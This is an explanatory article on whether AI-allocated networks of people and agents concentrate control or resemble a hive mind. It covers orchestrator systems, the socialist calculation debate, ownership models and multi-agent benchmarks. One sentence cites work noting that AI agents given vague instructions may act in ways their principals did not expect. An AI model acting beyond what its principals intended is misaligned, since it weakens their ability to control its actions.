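# Would a centrally coordinated network of humans and machines concentrate control dangerously, and is it like a hive mind?

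## What is a centrally coordinated network of humans and machines?

A centrally coordinated network of humans and machines is a group of people and AI systems in which one member decides who does what, and with which resources. That member, the allocator, may be a person, an institution or an AI system. The other members are specialists, such as a surgeon, a trucking firm, a program that forecasts demand, or an AI agent (a program, usually built on a language model, that can plan and take actions on its own). Armies, hospitals and large companies already fit much of this description. A newer possibility is that an AI system could allocate work and resources to far more members than a human manager could handle, and across many organisations at once.

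Supporters expect such a network to give each task to the person or machine that can do it best. Critics fear that whoever controls how tasks are assigned would gain lasting power over everyone else. They often compare the result to a hive mind, a collective in which the members' thinking or experience merges, wholly or in part, into one mind. Their usual example is the Borg from the television series *Star Trek*, a race of part-organic, part-machine beings who act as one collective and have no individual will. The Borg grow by capturing members of other species, fitting them with machinery and linking them to the collective.

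### What an allocator does

An allocator gathers reports, divides a goal into tasks, assigns the tasks to members, checks the results and moves resources to where they are short. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 account by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes a small working example, a tool that answers research questions. A lead agent receives the user's question, draws up a plan and saves it outside the conversation in case the conversation grows too long for the model to hold. It then creates subagents and gives each one an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its task. The subagents search at the same time and send back their findings. The lead agent combines these and creates more subagents if it judges that the findings are not enough. Once they are, a final agent adds the citations.

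Most of the difficulty was in dividing the work. When the lead agent gave a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple queries. The engineers therefore wrote rules for how many agents to use: one for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. The subagents could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent could not redirect them once they had started, so it waited for the whole batch to finish. Subagents could share findings only through the lead agent. This made the lead agent a hub (the point in a network through which the other members must communicate or trade) as well as an allocator.

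Whoever assigns a task usually hands over some authority with it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish delegation from merely splitting up work because a delegator also assigns responsibility and authority, and someone has to answer for the outcome. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) adds that people who give an AI agent vague instructions also give it considerable authority over how it does the job, which leaves it more room to act in ways they did not expect. The recognised authority to decide how a resource or task is handled is called decision rights. Delegators can grant a little of this authority or a lot. In what Tomašev and colleagues call atomic execution, an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, whereas in open-ended delegation it may break up the objective, pursue goals it chooses along the way,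 and assign parts of the work to others.

Humans can delegate to AI systems, and AI systems can delegate to each other or to humans. AI systems already delegate to humans in ride-hailing and logistics, where companies use software to assign jobs to workers, put the jobs in order and set performance measures.

### One network, run two ways

Imagine an earthquake relief operation with 100 sites, including warehouses, clinics, kitchens and repair yards. At each site, people work alongside AI agents that count stock, predict demand and plan routes.

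In the first version, a relief agency runs one allocator, an AI system, for the whole network. Every evening each site reports its stock, vehicles, staff and local needs. The allocator turns the agency's goal, such as clean water in every district by Friday, into jobs. It orders site 12 to send 400 water filters to site 40, checks the next day that they arrived, and shifts two trucks from the coast to the hills. The agency holds the entire budget. A site chooses its drivers, its roads and what to unload first. It may object to an order, but the allocator rules on the objection.

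In the second version there is no allocator. Donors pay each site directly, in proportion to the number of people it serves, and each site owns its stock and vehicles. When site 40 runs short of filters, it asks the other sites. Site 12 offers some in exchange for money or the loan of a truck, and site 40 accepts or looks elsewhere. Each site has to keep its agreements and has no claim on what another site owns.

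| Decision | One allocator | Trading sites |
|---|---|---|
| How to carry out a job | The site | The site |
| How much stock to hold | The allocator | The site |
| Where surplus stock goes | The allocator | Seller and buyer, by agreement |
| Which other sites to deal with | The allocator | The site |
| Whether to turn down a request | The allocator, after hearing the site | The site |
| How to spend relief money | The agency, through the allocator | Each site, from its own share |

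Each version has a weakness. If the allocator misjudges where the water is needed, all 100 sites act on the mistake. If the sites trade instead, one that serves few people but has lost everything will have little money and nothing to barter, and nobody will have the authority to send it help from another site's stores.

### Coordination, allocation, control and a shared mind

Arguments about such networks tend to confuse four different things. The weakest is coordination, which means only that actions fit together and doesn't require anyone to be in charge. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, gives Wikipedia as an example. One contributor leaves an article incomplete, a later reader notices the gap and fills it, and millions of such steps produce an encyclopedia. Heylighen calls this stigmergy, meaning that the traces of one action in a shared medium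 prompt the next action. Trading sites also coordinate people, through offers and prices.

Allocation is narrower, because someone assigns the actions. A volunteer who draws up the rota for a food bank allocates shifts, but if a helper refuses one, the volunteer can only ask somebody else.

An allocator has control when it can enforce its assignments. An organisation chart may not show whether the relief agency can do this. The agency's orders bind if it can cut off a disobedient site's fuel and money, but they are closer to advice if the site has its own donors and trucks. Enforcement can also exist without a central allocator. Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents and people who take on tasks in an open market to work under contracts that automatically penalise a breach and protect the party doing the work. Members of such a market would choose their obligations but could not abandon them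 without penalty.

A shared mind, in which members think or feel as one, is different from central coordination. All 100 sites could follow the allocator's instructions exactly while every nurse and driver kept private thoughts, disliked the plan and said so. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts. The accounting system did more than the scribe understood, and he could play his part in it without sharing anyone's mind. Minds might also, in principle, merge without any of them giving orders to the rest. So evidence of central control is not in itself evidence of a hive mind, or vice versa.

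### Four layouts

A network's layout is its pattern of links, where a link is a channel that two members use to communicate or trade. Let *n* be the number of ordinary members, not counting any hub or manager placed over them.

In a **hub-and-spoke** layout, each member has one link, to the hub, so *n* members need *n* links. The relief network needs 100, and each new site adds one. The hub has to relay every message between sites.

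A **hierarchy** puts managers between the top and the other members. Everyone except the person or system at the top has exactly one link upward, so *n* members and *m* middle managers make *n* + *m* links. With ten regional offices of ten sites each, the relief network has 110 links. The top now deals with ten offices instead of 100 sites, but a message between sites in different regions has to cross four links instead of two. Organisation theorists call the number of subordinates one manager can handle the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to machines, asking how many worker agents one orchestrating agent can direct, and how many agents a human expert can oversee before getting tired and missing errors. They expect the answer to vary with the task, with critical work needing closer and more expensive oversight.

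In a **market**, links form between members who deal with each other. If each member has *k* trading partners, there are *nk*/2 links, since each link joins two members. With six partners each, the 100 sites have 300 links. Software can also work this way. Under the Contract Net Protocol, which dates from 1980, an agent announces a task, other agents bid according to what they can do, and the announcer picks a bidder. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this kind of bidding to a central registry of everyone's skills and past record, which they think unlikely to scale. A marketplace can still be a hub if every member has to post bids in one place, because the owner of that place sits between all of them, even if the owner assigns no tasks.

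In an **all-to-all** layout, every member is linked to every other. Each of the *n* members has *n* − 1 links, and each link joins two members, so the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. That is 4,950 links for 100 members and 499,500 for 1,000. Adding a 101st member would require 100 new links, compared with one in a hub-and-spoke network.

This arithmetic explains much of the appeal of a centre, which needs far fewer channels. But the arrangement of channels doesn't determine who is in charge. A telephone exchange connects callers without giving them orders, and an army may have one commander even if every soldier can radio every other soldier.

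### From the world brain to the AI orchestrator

The idea that a society might work like a single organism is much older than the computer. In the late nineteenth century, the British philosopher Herbert Spencer called society an organism, but he wrote that its consciousness is "diffused throughout the aggregate" rather than concentrated in a small part, as it is in an animal. Heylighen, who quotes this passage, traces two other lines of thought that led to the modern idea.

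One line of proposals concerned knowledge. In 1935 the Belgian Paul Otlet, a founder of information science, imagined machinery that would record everything in the universe as it happened and let anyone read any part of the record on a screen from an armchair. Three years later the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopaedia. A large staff would continually index human knowledge, and everyone would have access to it. Wells hoped the resulting common understanding would end human conflict. His scheme would have gathered the world's knowledge into one institution, but he gave that institution no power to assign people tasks.

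The other line of thought was spiritual. Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982 for a humanity that would reach a higher consciousness together, partly through meditation. In the 1990s the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress applied the idea to the internet. He argued that complex systems shift to a new level of organisation once they have enough parts interacting fast enough, and he compared the almost ten billion people on Earth to ten billion neurons in the brain. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy. The usual figure for neurons is nearer 100 billion, and a match in numbers would not explain how or why the new level should appear.

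In 1996 Heylighen and the mathematician Ben Goertzel founded a research group on the global brain. With his student Johan Bollen, Heylighen also designed a way for the web to learn by strengthening the link between two pages when a reader opened them in quick succession, much as connections between neurons strengthen with use. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, he defined the global brain as the network of all people, their computers and the links between them, and added that "No person, organization or computer is in control of this system". It would give advice that people were free to ignore. In the terms above, this is coordination without allocation, and Heylighen rejected both the comparison with the Borg and the charge that such ideas serve totalitarian rule. He recognised that websites would have to agree on a common standard before the web could learn as a whole,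 and that one huge database of everybody's browsing would be a tempting way to avoid this problem. But he thought such a database fitted the idea poorly and would probably be only a short-term solution.

Unlike the global brain, the AI orchestrators of 2025 and 2026, systems that direct other AI agents, have one program that assigns the work. They have grown quickly. Anthropic's 2025 research tool typically ran three to five subagents at a time. In July 2026, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) described how the software company Cursor had set swarms of agents to build a web browser and the database program SQLite from scratch. That November, according to *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), the model Claude Fable 5.2 started 1,000 agents that built a working operating system for a laptop in about eight days. It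 used another 1,000 to turn a famous proof into a form that a computer can check. This took 30 hours, while an earlier model had needed 11 days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) identifies the proof as that of Fermat's Last Theorem.

These systems show that an AI allocator can run a large number of software agents for days, but they are weaker evidence about a network that includes people. The lead agent creates each subagent for a task. The subagent owns nothing, has no other employer and cannot resign, so whatever allocates its work also controls it. The staff of a relief site can resign and may have their own view of where the filters should go, and the site may have savings and outside supporters.

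Not everyone expects a single centre. Evans and colleagues think the old vision of one giant machine mind is "almost certainly wrong". They foresee billions of people and even more AI agents in shifting groups, where one human might direct many agents, one AI might serve many humans, or many of each might work together. They expect intelligence to grow the way a city does. They may well be right about this, but power could still be concentrated, because a single body could control what many separate minds are allowed to do.

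The dispute is therefore about three questions. Can central allocation work at all when so much of the knowledge at each site is never reported? If it does work, does it give the allocator, or its owner, dangerous and perhaps permanent power over the other members? And does comparing the network to a hive mind help people judge that danger, or does it draw their attention to merged minds when the problem is who can refuse an order?

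## Can one centre know enough to run the whole?

In the relief network, every site files a report each evening, and the allocator works from these reports. A driver may know that the bridge on the hill road can carry a loaded truck only in dry weather, and a nurse may know that families from one valley avoid the clinic because of an old quarrel, but the report form has no place for either fact. If the best use of the trucks depends on such facts, a faster computer at the centre will not help until somebody sends them there. Economists argued about this problem for much of the twentieth century, and AI has reopened the debate.

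### The socialist calculation debate

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025), traces the dispute to Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not allocate resources efficiently. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody buys or sells them, so machines and raw materials have no genuine market prices, and planners cannot tell whether a bridge is a better use of steel than a tractor. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a central planner with enough information could allocate resources efficiently. In Lange's scheme, a planning board would set prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short and lowering the price of whatever piled up. Lange later decided that this method was out of date. In a 1967 passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*, he proposed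 putting the equations on a computer and getting the solution "in less than a second".

Lange's answer to Mises did not deal with the objection Friedrich Hayek raised in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek granted that if one mind had all the facts, the best use of resources would follow by logic alone, but he argued that no mind ever does. Each person holds a few incomplete facts, some of which contradict what other people believe. A panel of experts might gather the scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper uses such knowledge to make a living filling half-empty steamers. Someone else knows of an idle machine, or of surplus stock that could fill a gap when supplies fail.

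Hayek gave two reasons why people could not report all this to a planning board. Statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. A count of 40 trucks does not show that six cannot climb the hill road. Circumstances also change every day, so a plan that was right when the reports came in may be wrong by the time the orders go out. He concluded that the "man on the spot" had to make the decision.

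That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied it. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Either way the price rises, and firms that use tin do not need to know why. They use less of it or switch to substitutes, which pushes up the price of the substitutes too. Soon the shortage has changed the decisions of thousands of people who do not know its cause. Hayek did not expect the adjustment to be perfect, and he accepted that it works less well when prices are slow to move.

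A planner could imitate part of this. In 1939 the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich worked out a mathematical method for choosing a production plan that also generates prices. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) restates the result for an economy in which machines do all the work. A plan meets the basic condition for an optimum if one can attach a "shadow price" to every good that consumers never buy, such as an engine that goes into a car, so that every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Central optimisation can therefore produce the same plan as profit-seeking firms. But the calculation requires a complete table of what every process uses and produces, and it covers only a single moment, with no new technology. Hayek had already accepted that a fully informed planner would need such prices, but he denied that anyone could fill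 in the table.

Some of Hayek's examples are out of date, since a booking system can now show a distant office which ships are half empty. Tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot easily write down or pass on, is harder to send to a central office. A mechanic may sense that an engine is about to fail without being able to explain how they can tell. The word "tacit" does not appear in Hayek's essay, but later economists have read the idea into his argument. Much of the present dispute is about whether AI can extract this knowledge too.

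### Headquarters, managers and who should own the trucks

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built a model to find out whether Hayek's conclusion still holds if one centre can know enough to run the whole. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two of its cafés. Each site has an asset, such as a building or a fleet of trucks. Ownership matters because no contract can cover everything that might happen, and the owner of an asset holds the decision rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

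The parties first agree on who will own the assets. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, as when a café manager learns what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce something together and divide the gains. Each party bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only part of the benefit, so everybody tends to do too little. The better ownership arrangement is the one that encourages more effort and so yields more in total.

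The model divides the gains using the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory. The formula supposes that the three parties arrive one at a time, and gives each party the average of what it adds on arrival across all six possible orders. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the two managers cannot produce anything jointly unless headquarters is present. A manager who arrives before headquarters, as happens in three of the six orders, therefore adds only what he or she could produce alone. In one order the manager arrives after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining two the manager arrives last and completes the network.

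The answer then depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the value of a manager's extra effort when headquarters directs both sites' assets together, divided by its value when headquarters directs one site's asset alone. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing. The local autonomy parameter, α, is the share of that one-site value the manager could achieve without headquarters. It ranges from 0, when the manager could achieve none of it, to 1.

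Let *v* be the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters and one site's asset. If headquarters owns everything, a manager alone has nothing to work with, so the three orders in which he or she arrives early contribute nothing. The order in which the manager joins headquarters contributes λ*v*/6, because headquarters brings both assets. If the managers own their sites, the same order contributes only *v*/6, but the early arrivals now contribute α*v*/2. The completed network has all the assets in either case, so it makes no difference to the comparison. Managers therefore have the stronger incentive under central ownership when

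λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which is the same as λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive when it owns the assets as when it doesn't. It follows that central ownership yields more in total if λ, the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, exceeds 1 + 3α (Proposition 1). When α is 0.5, coordination would have to make that effort more than 2.5 times as valuable.

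Proposition 2 adds Hayek's idea of local knowledge. Suppose the trucks at each site are useless without the local manager's knowledge of the roads, and the manager cannot transfer this knowledge to anyone. If headquarters owns both fleets but works with only one manager, the other fleet stands idle. The term λ*v*/6 therefore shrinks to *v*/6. Local ownership still offers *v*/6 + α*v*/2, so it is now better however large λ is.

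The same step shows how AI could reverse the result. Once a system can turn the manager's knowledge into data, headquarters can acquire that knowledge along with the trucks, and Proposition 1 applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to models that learn expert habits from transcripts of people at work, driving from vehicle fleet records, and local demand from till data at chains such as Walmart.

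### The 100-site network

Even a centre that could obtain all the knowledge might be unable to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information per second. They therefore extend the model to *N* managers and let headquarters process only *K* of the *N* assets in time to coordinate them. Proposition 3 states that, if the managers are alike, central ownership yields more when

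λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For the relief network, *N* is 100. Suppose α is 0.5, meaning a site's extra effort achieves half as much alone as with the agency's help. The second bracket is 1 + 0.5 × 101/99, or about 1.51. If the agency can process reports from only ten sites before it has to act, *N*/*K* is 10 and λ must exceed about 15.1. A week the manager of site 12 spends learning which roads flood would have to be worth about 15 times as much under joint direction. If an AI system can process all 100 sites, the threshold falls to about 1.5.

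| Sites the centre can process | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Doubling the centre's capacity halves the threshold, while even making a site completely self-sufficient only about doubles it. Processing power therefore matters a great deal in this model, and AI is adding to it quickly. Language models can take in hundreds of pages at once and look up further records as needed.

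The figure of 15.1 probably overstates the old obstacle. In the equations behind Proposition 3, a site that headquarters owns but cannot process contributes nothing when it works with headquarters in a partial coalition. It would be more natural to assume that such a site loses only the gain from coordination and keeps its ordinary value. The same algebra then gives a threshold of 1 + (*N*/*K*) × α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1), which is about 6.1 when headquarters can process ten of the 100 sites. Both versions give 1.5 when it can process all 100. More processing power still favours the centre, but the centre starts at less of a disadvantage.

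### What the model assumes

All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Even if λ is below the threshold, central ownership may still yield more, for example because headquarters' own investment in a forecasting system is worth more than anything the managers do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also don't estimate λ or α for any real organisation. Their result is good evidence about the direction in which cheaper information shifts ownership, but it doesn't show whether a given hospital or relief agency has crossed the threshold.

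The ban on coalitions between managers is a bigger problem. It makes even the model's decentralised arrangement a hub-and-spoke network, in which sites own their trucks but can work together only if headquarters takes part. The comparison leaves out the trading version of the relief network, where site 40 asks site 12 directly for filters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not work out the result without the ban, but their method makes this easy for two sites. If the managers could pool their assets and get the same multiplier, the threshold would rise from 1 + 3α to (1 + 2α)/(1 − α). At α = 0.5 that is 4 instead of 2.5, and as α approaches 1 the threshold grows without limit, so no fixed coordination gain would be enough to justify central ownership.

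A large network has a reason to use a hub, since direct links between all its members are numerous and expensive to maintain. But AI could also make it cheaper for sites to find each other, bargain and check that a delivery arrived, which would weaken the case for routing everything through headquarters.

Another simplification is that λ is the same no matter which assets headquarters combines, or how many. In a real network, two sites that share a road may gain a lot from a joint schedule, while a clinic on the coast and a repair yard in the mountains gain almost nothing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest reading λ as a lower bound on the gains. But if the large gains occur mostly within clusters of sites, ten regional offices could capture most of them, and a national allocator would add little.

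Finally, the model ranks arrangements by total output and leaves out what an owner might later do to the other parties. Under central ownership, a manager who walks away earns nothing. Central ownership still wins in the model, partly because coordination matters more than what the manager could earn after leaving, and the only harm is a weaker incentive to work hard. In a real network, the manager would also be in a poor position to refuse an order. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat political power separately and think the danger depends on how accountable those who hold it are. They argue that centralisation may become more efficient, but they don't claim that it would be safe.

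### Forces that push decisions outwards

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that could keep decisions local. In 2025, they thought people still had an advantage in physical dexterity, reading faces and handling rare situations that leave little data to learn from. Even if machines made every decision, a rover on Mars could not wait minutes for instructions from Earth, and separate AI agents might need their own authority to handle unforeseen events. Laws may prevent firms from merging or pooling personal data, and people may prefer a human judge or pilot. They also suspect that local decisions do better in turbulent periods, which would include the weeks after an earthquake. But they expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

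Their early evidence is consistent with that expectation but doesn't establish it. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of retail sales in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Chains such as Mrs. Fields and Walmart used software to move decisions from stores to head offices long before modern AI. But big retailers also grew for other reasons, and a firm's share of sales doesn't measure how much its store managers can decide.

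*AI won't fix central planning*, a reply from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, disputes that AI can capture tacit knowledge. It gives the example of a bank manager who senses in a loan meeting that something is wrong with the borrower's story but could not list the cues. A model could train on recordings of such meetings, but somebody would have to choose what to record, and might keep the transcript and the accounts while leaving out the handshake. The data would therefore already contain a human judgement about what matters.

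This is true, but the model might still predict bad loans as well as she does. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example of a skill that no theory could replace, and cars now drive themselves. The Cosmos Institute acknowledges this and answers that driving involves physical movement in a constrained setting, whereas lending depends on social meaning. That difference may last, but only tests in particular occupations can show whether it does.

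Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts that AI can make tacit knowledge transferable, but argues that this knowledge could also move outwards from the centre. In a franchise, much of the skill in marketing and supply is at headquarters, while the local operator often follows a manual. If AI can make headquarters' know-how available to others, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig briefly mention this possibility but think headquarters would keep the advantage wherever coordination matters a lot.

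Goldfarb adds that AI lets one person do work that used to require a department. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. He also expects access to spread widely, as it did with personal computers and the internet. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI. He finds no specific reason in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter why more powerful systems should stay in fewer hands. In the model, a manager with AI would have a higher α, which would raise every threshold in the table.

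His examples are less clear on who ends up with control. He points to Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, where many small sellers make their own business decisions with tools that used to be available only to big firms. But the sellers all depend on the platform, which can change its fees or remove a shop. Likewise, even if many people use AI, a few companies may still own the systems. AI could well let more people make everyday decisions while those companies gain more power to set the terms. Goldfarb recognises that his outcome requires competition between AI developers, and says regulation that allows open models would help.

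### A simulated contest between planner and market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a central planner with markets in simulated economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner receives an estimate of demand that is off by about 3% on average and a table, *A*, of how much each sector needs from every other. It calculates total output *x* from final demand *d* with the formula *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. This total includes the steel needed for trucks, the coal needed for that steel, and so on down the supply chain. In the market version, firms produce more when their margins are good, and prices respond to shortages over ten rounds. A second market version has stronger mechanisms for smoothing prices and hedging against shortages.

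The score adds up 11 kinds of loss, including unmet need, inequality, corruption and violations of rights. Across ten simulated economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.27 for the improved market and 0.31 for the ordinary one. The planner had the lowest loss in every economy under all 25 sets of weights, and its average loss was lower than that of both markets in each of 100 further economies.

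Fernández Salguero warns against reading this as proof that planning is better. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, and in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm at all. No firm could enter an empty sector, however high the price went, whereas the planner set a target for every sector. The firms also did not have to buy inputs from each other, so the two systems did not use the same technology. The score rewarded putting essential goods first, and only the planner had a rule for doing so. The program also fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero. Running the program more often would not help, because every run contains the same flaws.

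The most serious flaw for Hayek's question is that the planner started the contest with knowledge that Hayek thought nobody could collect. It had the full production table, the capacity and labour needs of every sector, and an average of the hidden local information.

The program ran the core input-output calculation for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, so Lange was right that computers could handle equations of this kind. Getting true numbers into the equations is the difficult part. The relief sites have a reason to understate their stock, since a site that admits to 600 spare filters will lose them. In one of the simulation's tests, members exaggerated their needs by 15% to 140%, and penalties made this unprofitable on average. But the auditor in that test had a good independent estimate of each member's true need, which nobody could tamper with, and an allocator with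 information that good would hardly need the reports.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Better sensors and stricter audits can only reveal facts that already exist, but several recent replies rest on the claim that much economic knowledge does not exist until people trade or try something. Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines*, a paper for the Canadian free-market think tank MEI, argue that prices come from bargaining between people who own things, and a planner cannot collect them beforehand. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can’t Calculate*, a 2025 review of a book that Boettke co-wrote, traces this knowledge to the right to say "no, thank you".

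The relief network illustrates this. If site 12 sets a price for its filters, it has to give them up when somebody pays, so the price is a fairly reliable sign of how much it wants to keep them. A number on the allocator's form carries no such commitment. However, the price is reliable only to the extent that the site is free to refuse, and it also reflects how much money the buyer has. For a site with nothing to offer, the form is a better guide to what it needs, despite its faults.

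The Cosmos Institute cites the Sony Walkman as a case of discovery. Sony's surveys before 1979 suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched the Walkman anyway, over the rest of the firm's objections, and people discovered that they wanted one. No survey could have found a preference that the product helped to create. But Morita was overruling people below him in a large hierarchy, so the story gives little support to local autonomy inside a firm and is a better argument for having several firms. If one allocator had controlled all the money for electronics and had trusted the surveys, nobody else could have tried. A central allocator can run experiments of its own, for instance by letting ten sites store water in ten different ways, but it has difficulty providing a trial that it believes to be a mistake.

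The AI company Thinking Machines draws a more general rule from Hayek in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (July 2026). It argues that workers continually produce new know-how, so AI must be as widely distributed as they are. It makes exceptions for chess and mathematics, where the goal can be stated in advance and no relevant information is hidden. The company builds tools for customising AI models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its exceptions suggest two sensible conditions for running a task centrally. Routing trucks between known depots comes fairly close to meeting them, unlike deciding how to regain the trust of the families who avoid the clinic.

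Markets also miss some of what people know. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, describes a software developer who knows that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer sees this as a technical trade-off. The managers who might see a privacy problem never hear of it, and no price change alerts them. Trading sites would have the same difficulty with any harm to people outside the trade.

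A centre could also use up the knowledge it depends on. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café example, a manager who owns nothing has less reason to study the neighbourhood. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises research by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar on a similar risk for society as a whole. People add to the common stock of knowledge as they learn for their own purposes. If AI agents make that learning seem unnecessary, the stock may shrink, and in the extreme case much of it could gradually disappear. An allocator trained on the habits of today's drivers and nurses might do well for years and then fail when conditions changed, because fewer people would have been learning anything new for it to record.

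These objections are strongest against a centre that tries to run everything, and much weaker against one that runs a good deal. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's essay accepts that total planning may be impossible but sees "a lot of room for 10xing current central planning", with considerable damage along the way. Acemoglu made a related point in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate about the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information to find the grain and used it to take as much as he could, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation. Allocating the grain well would have required far more knowledge.

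## Do teams of AI agents work better with a central coordinator?

Builders of AI agents can give the same task to differently organised teams and compare the results, whereas nobody can run the same economy once with a planner and once with a market. In these tests, a central coordinator helps most when a job splits into parts that several agents can work on separately. When each step depends on the one before, a single agent usually does better than any team. Agents that talk to each other directly often do about as well as agents under a coordinator.

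These experiments measure accuracy and cost on short tasks, with no humans in the teams. They can show why a builder might choose a central coordinator, but they provide no evidence about whether people would be safe under one.

### Five ways to organise the same agents

The broadest comparison comes from researchers at Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their first version covered 180 configurations, each pairing one model and one arrangement with one set of tasks. A revised version covers 260 configurations and six sets of tasks. They compared five arrangements:

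- A single agent does all the work.
- Three independent agents work without contact, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task among three subagents, checks what they send back and combines it, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and try to reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its subagents can also send each other some messages directly.

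Every arrangement had the same tools, the same instructions and an average of about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt (a token is a word or part of a word). The tokens a team used for discussion therefore left fewer for thinking. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models.

| Type of task | Single agent | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
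| Office work with 16 software tools | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

The simple average over the six rows is 45.5% for the single agent and 43.9% for the centralised team, so the team's one large gain roughly offsets its losses. In the financial tasks, one subagent could read news and regulations, another company filings, and a third assess the effect on operations, while a single agent had to read the sources in turn and covered less. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three short steps: look up the recipe, move the stone, and craft. The centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the agents' messages used up the budget.

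The debating teams beat the centralised ones on office work (66.4%), web research (34.7%) and crafting (33.2%), although a single agent was still far better at crafting. The centralised teams did better on financial analysis, where debate scored 60.9%, and on fixing bugs, where it scored 49.4%. Most of these gaps are small, and the bug-fixing and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks per configuration. On accuracy alone, a builder has little reason to prefer a central coordinator to debate.

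Coordination added many turns in both. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. A centralised team took 27.7, which is 285% more. Debate took 263% more turns than a single agent, and the hybrid took 515% more. If 4,800 tokens are spread evenly across turns, a single agent has about 670 for each turn, a centralised team about 170 and a hybrid team about 110. Kim and colleagues concluded that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. But that limit depends on the fixed budget, and a builder who will pay for more tokens can run much larger teams, as Anthropic did with its 1,000 agents.

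They also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents help when a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks and hurt when it solves more. The rule correctly predicted whether extra agents helped or hurt in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a task set. But the effect behind it was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for results from the same task set being similar.

The orchestrator did not have to be the strongest agent. In web research, a weak model directing strong ones scored slightly higher than a strong model directing weak ones, by 21% to 19% with OpenAI's models, 42% to 37% with Anthropic's and 23% to 18% with Google's.

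### What "error amplification" measures

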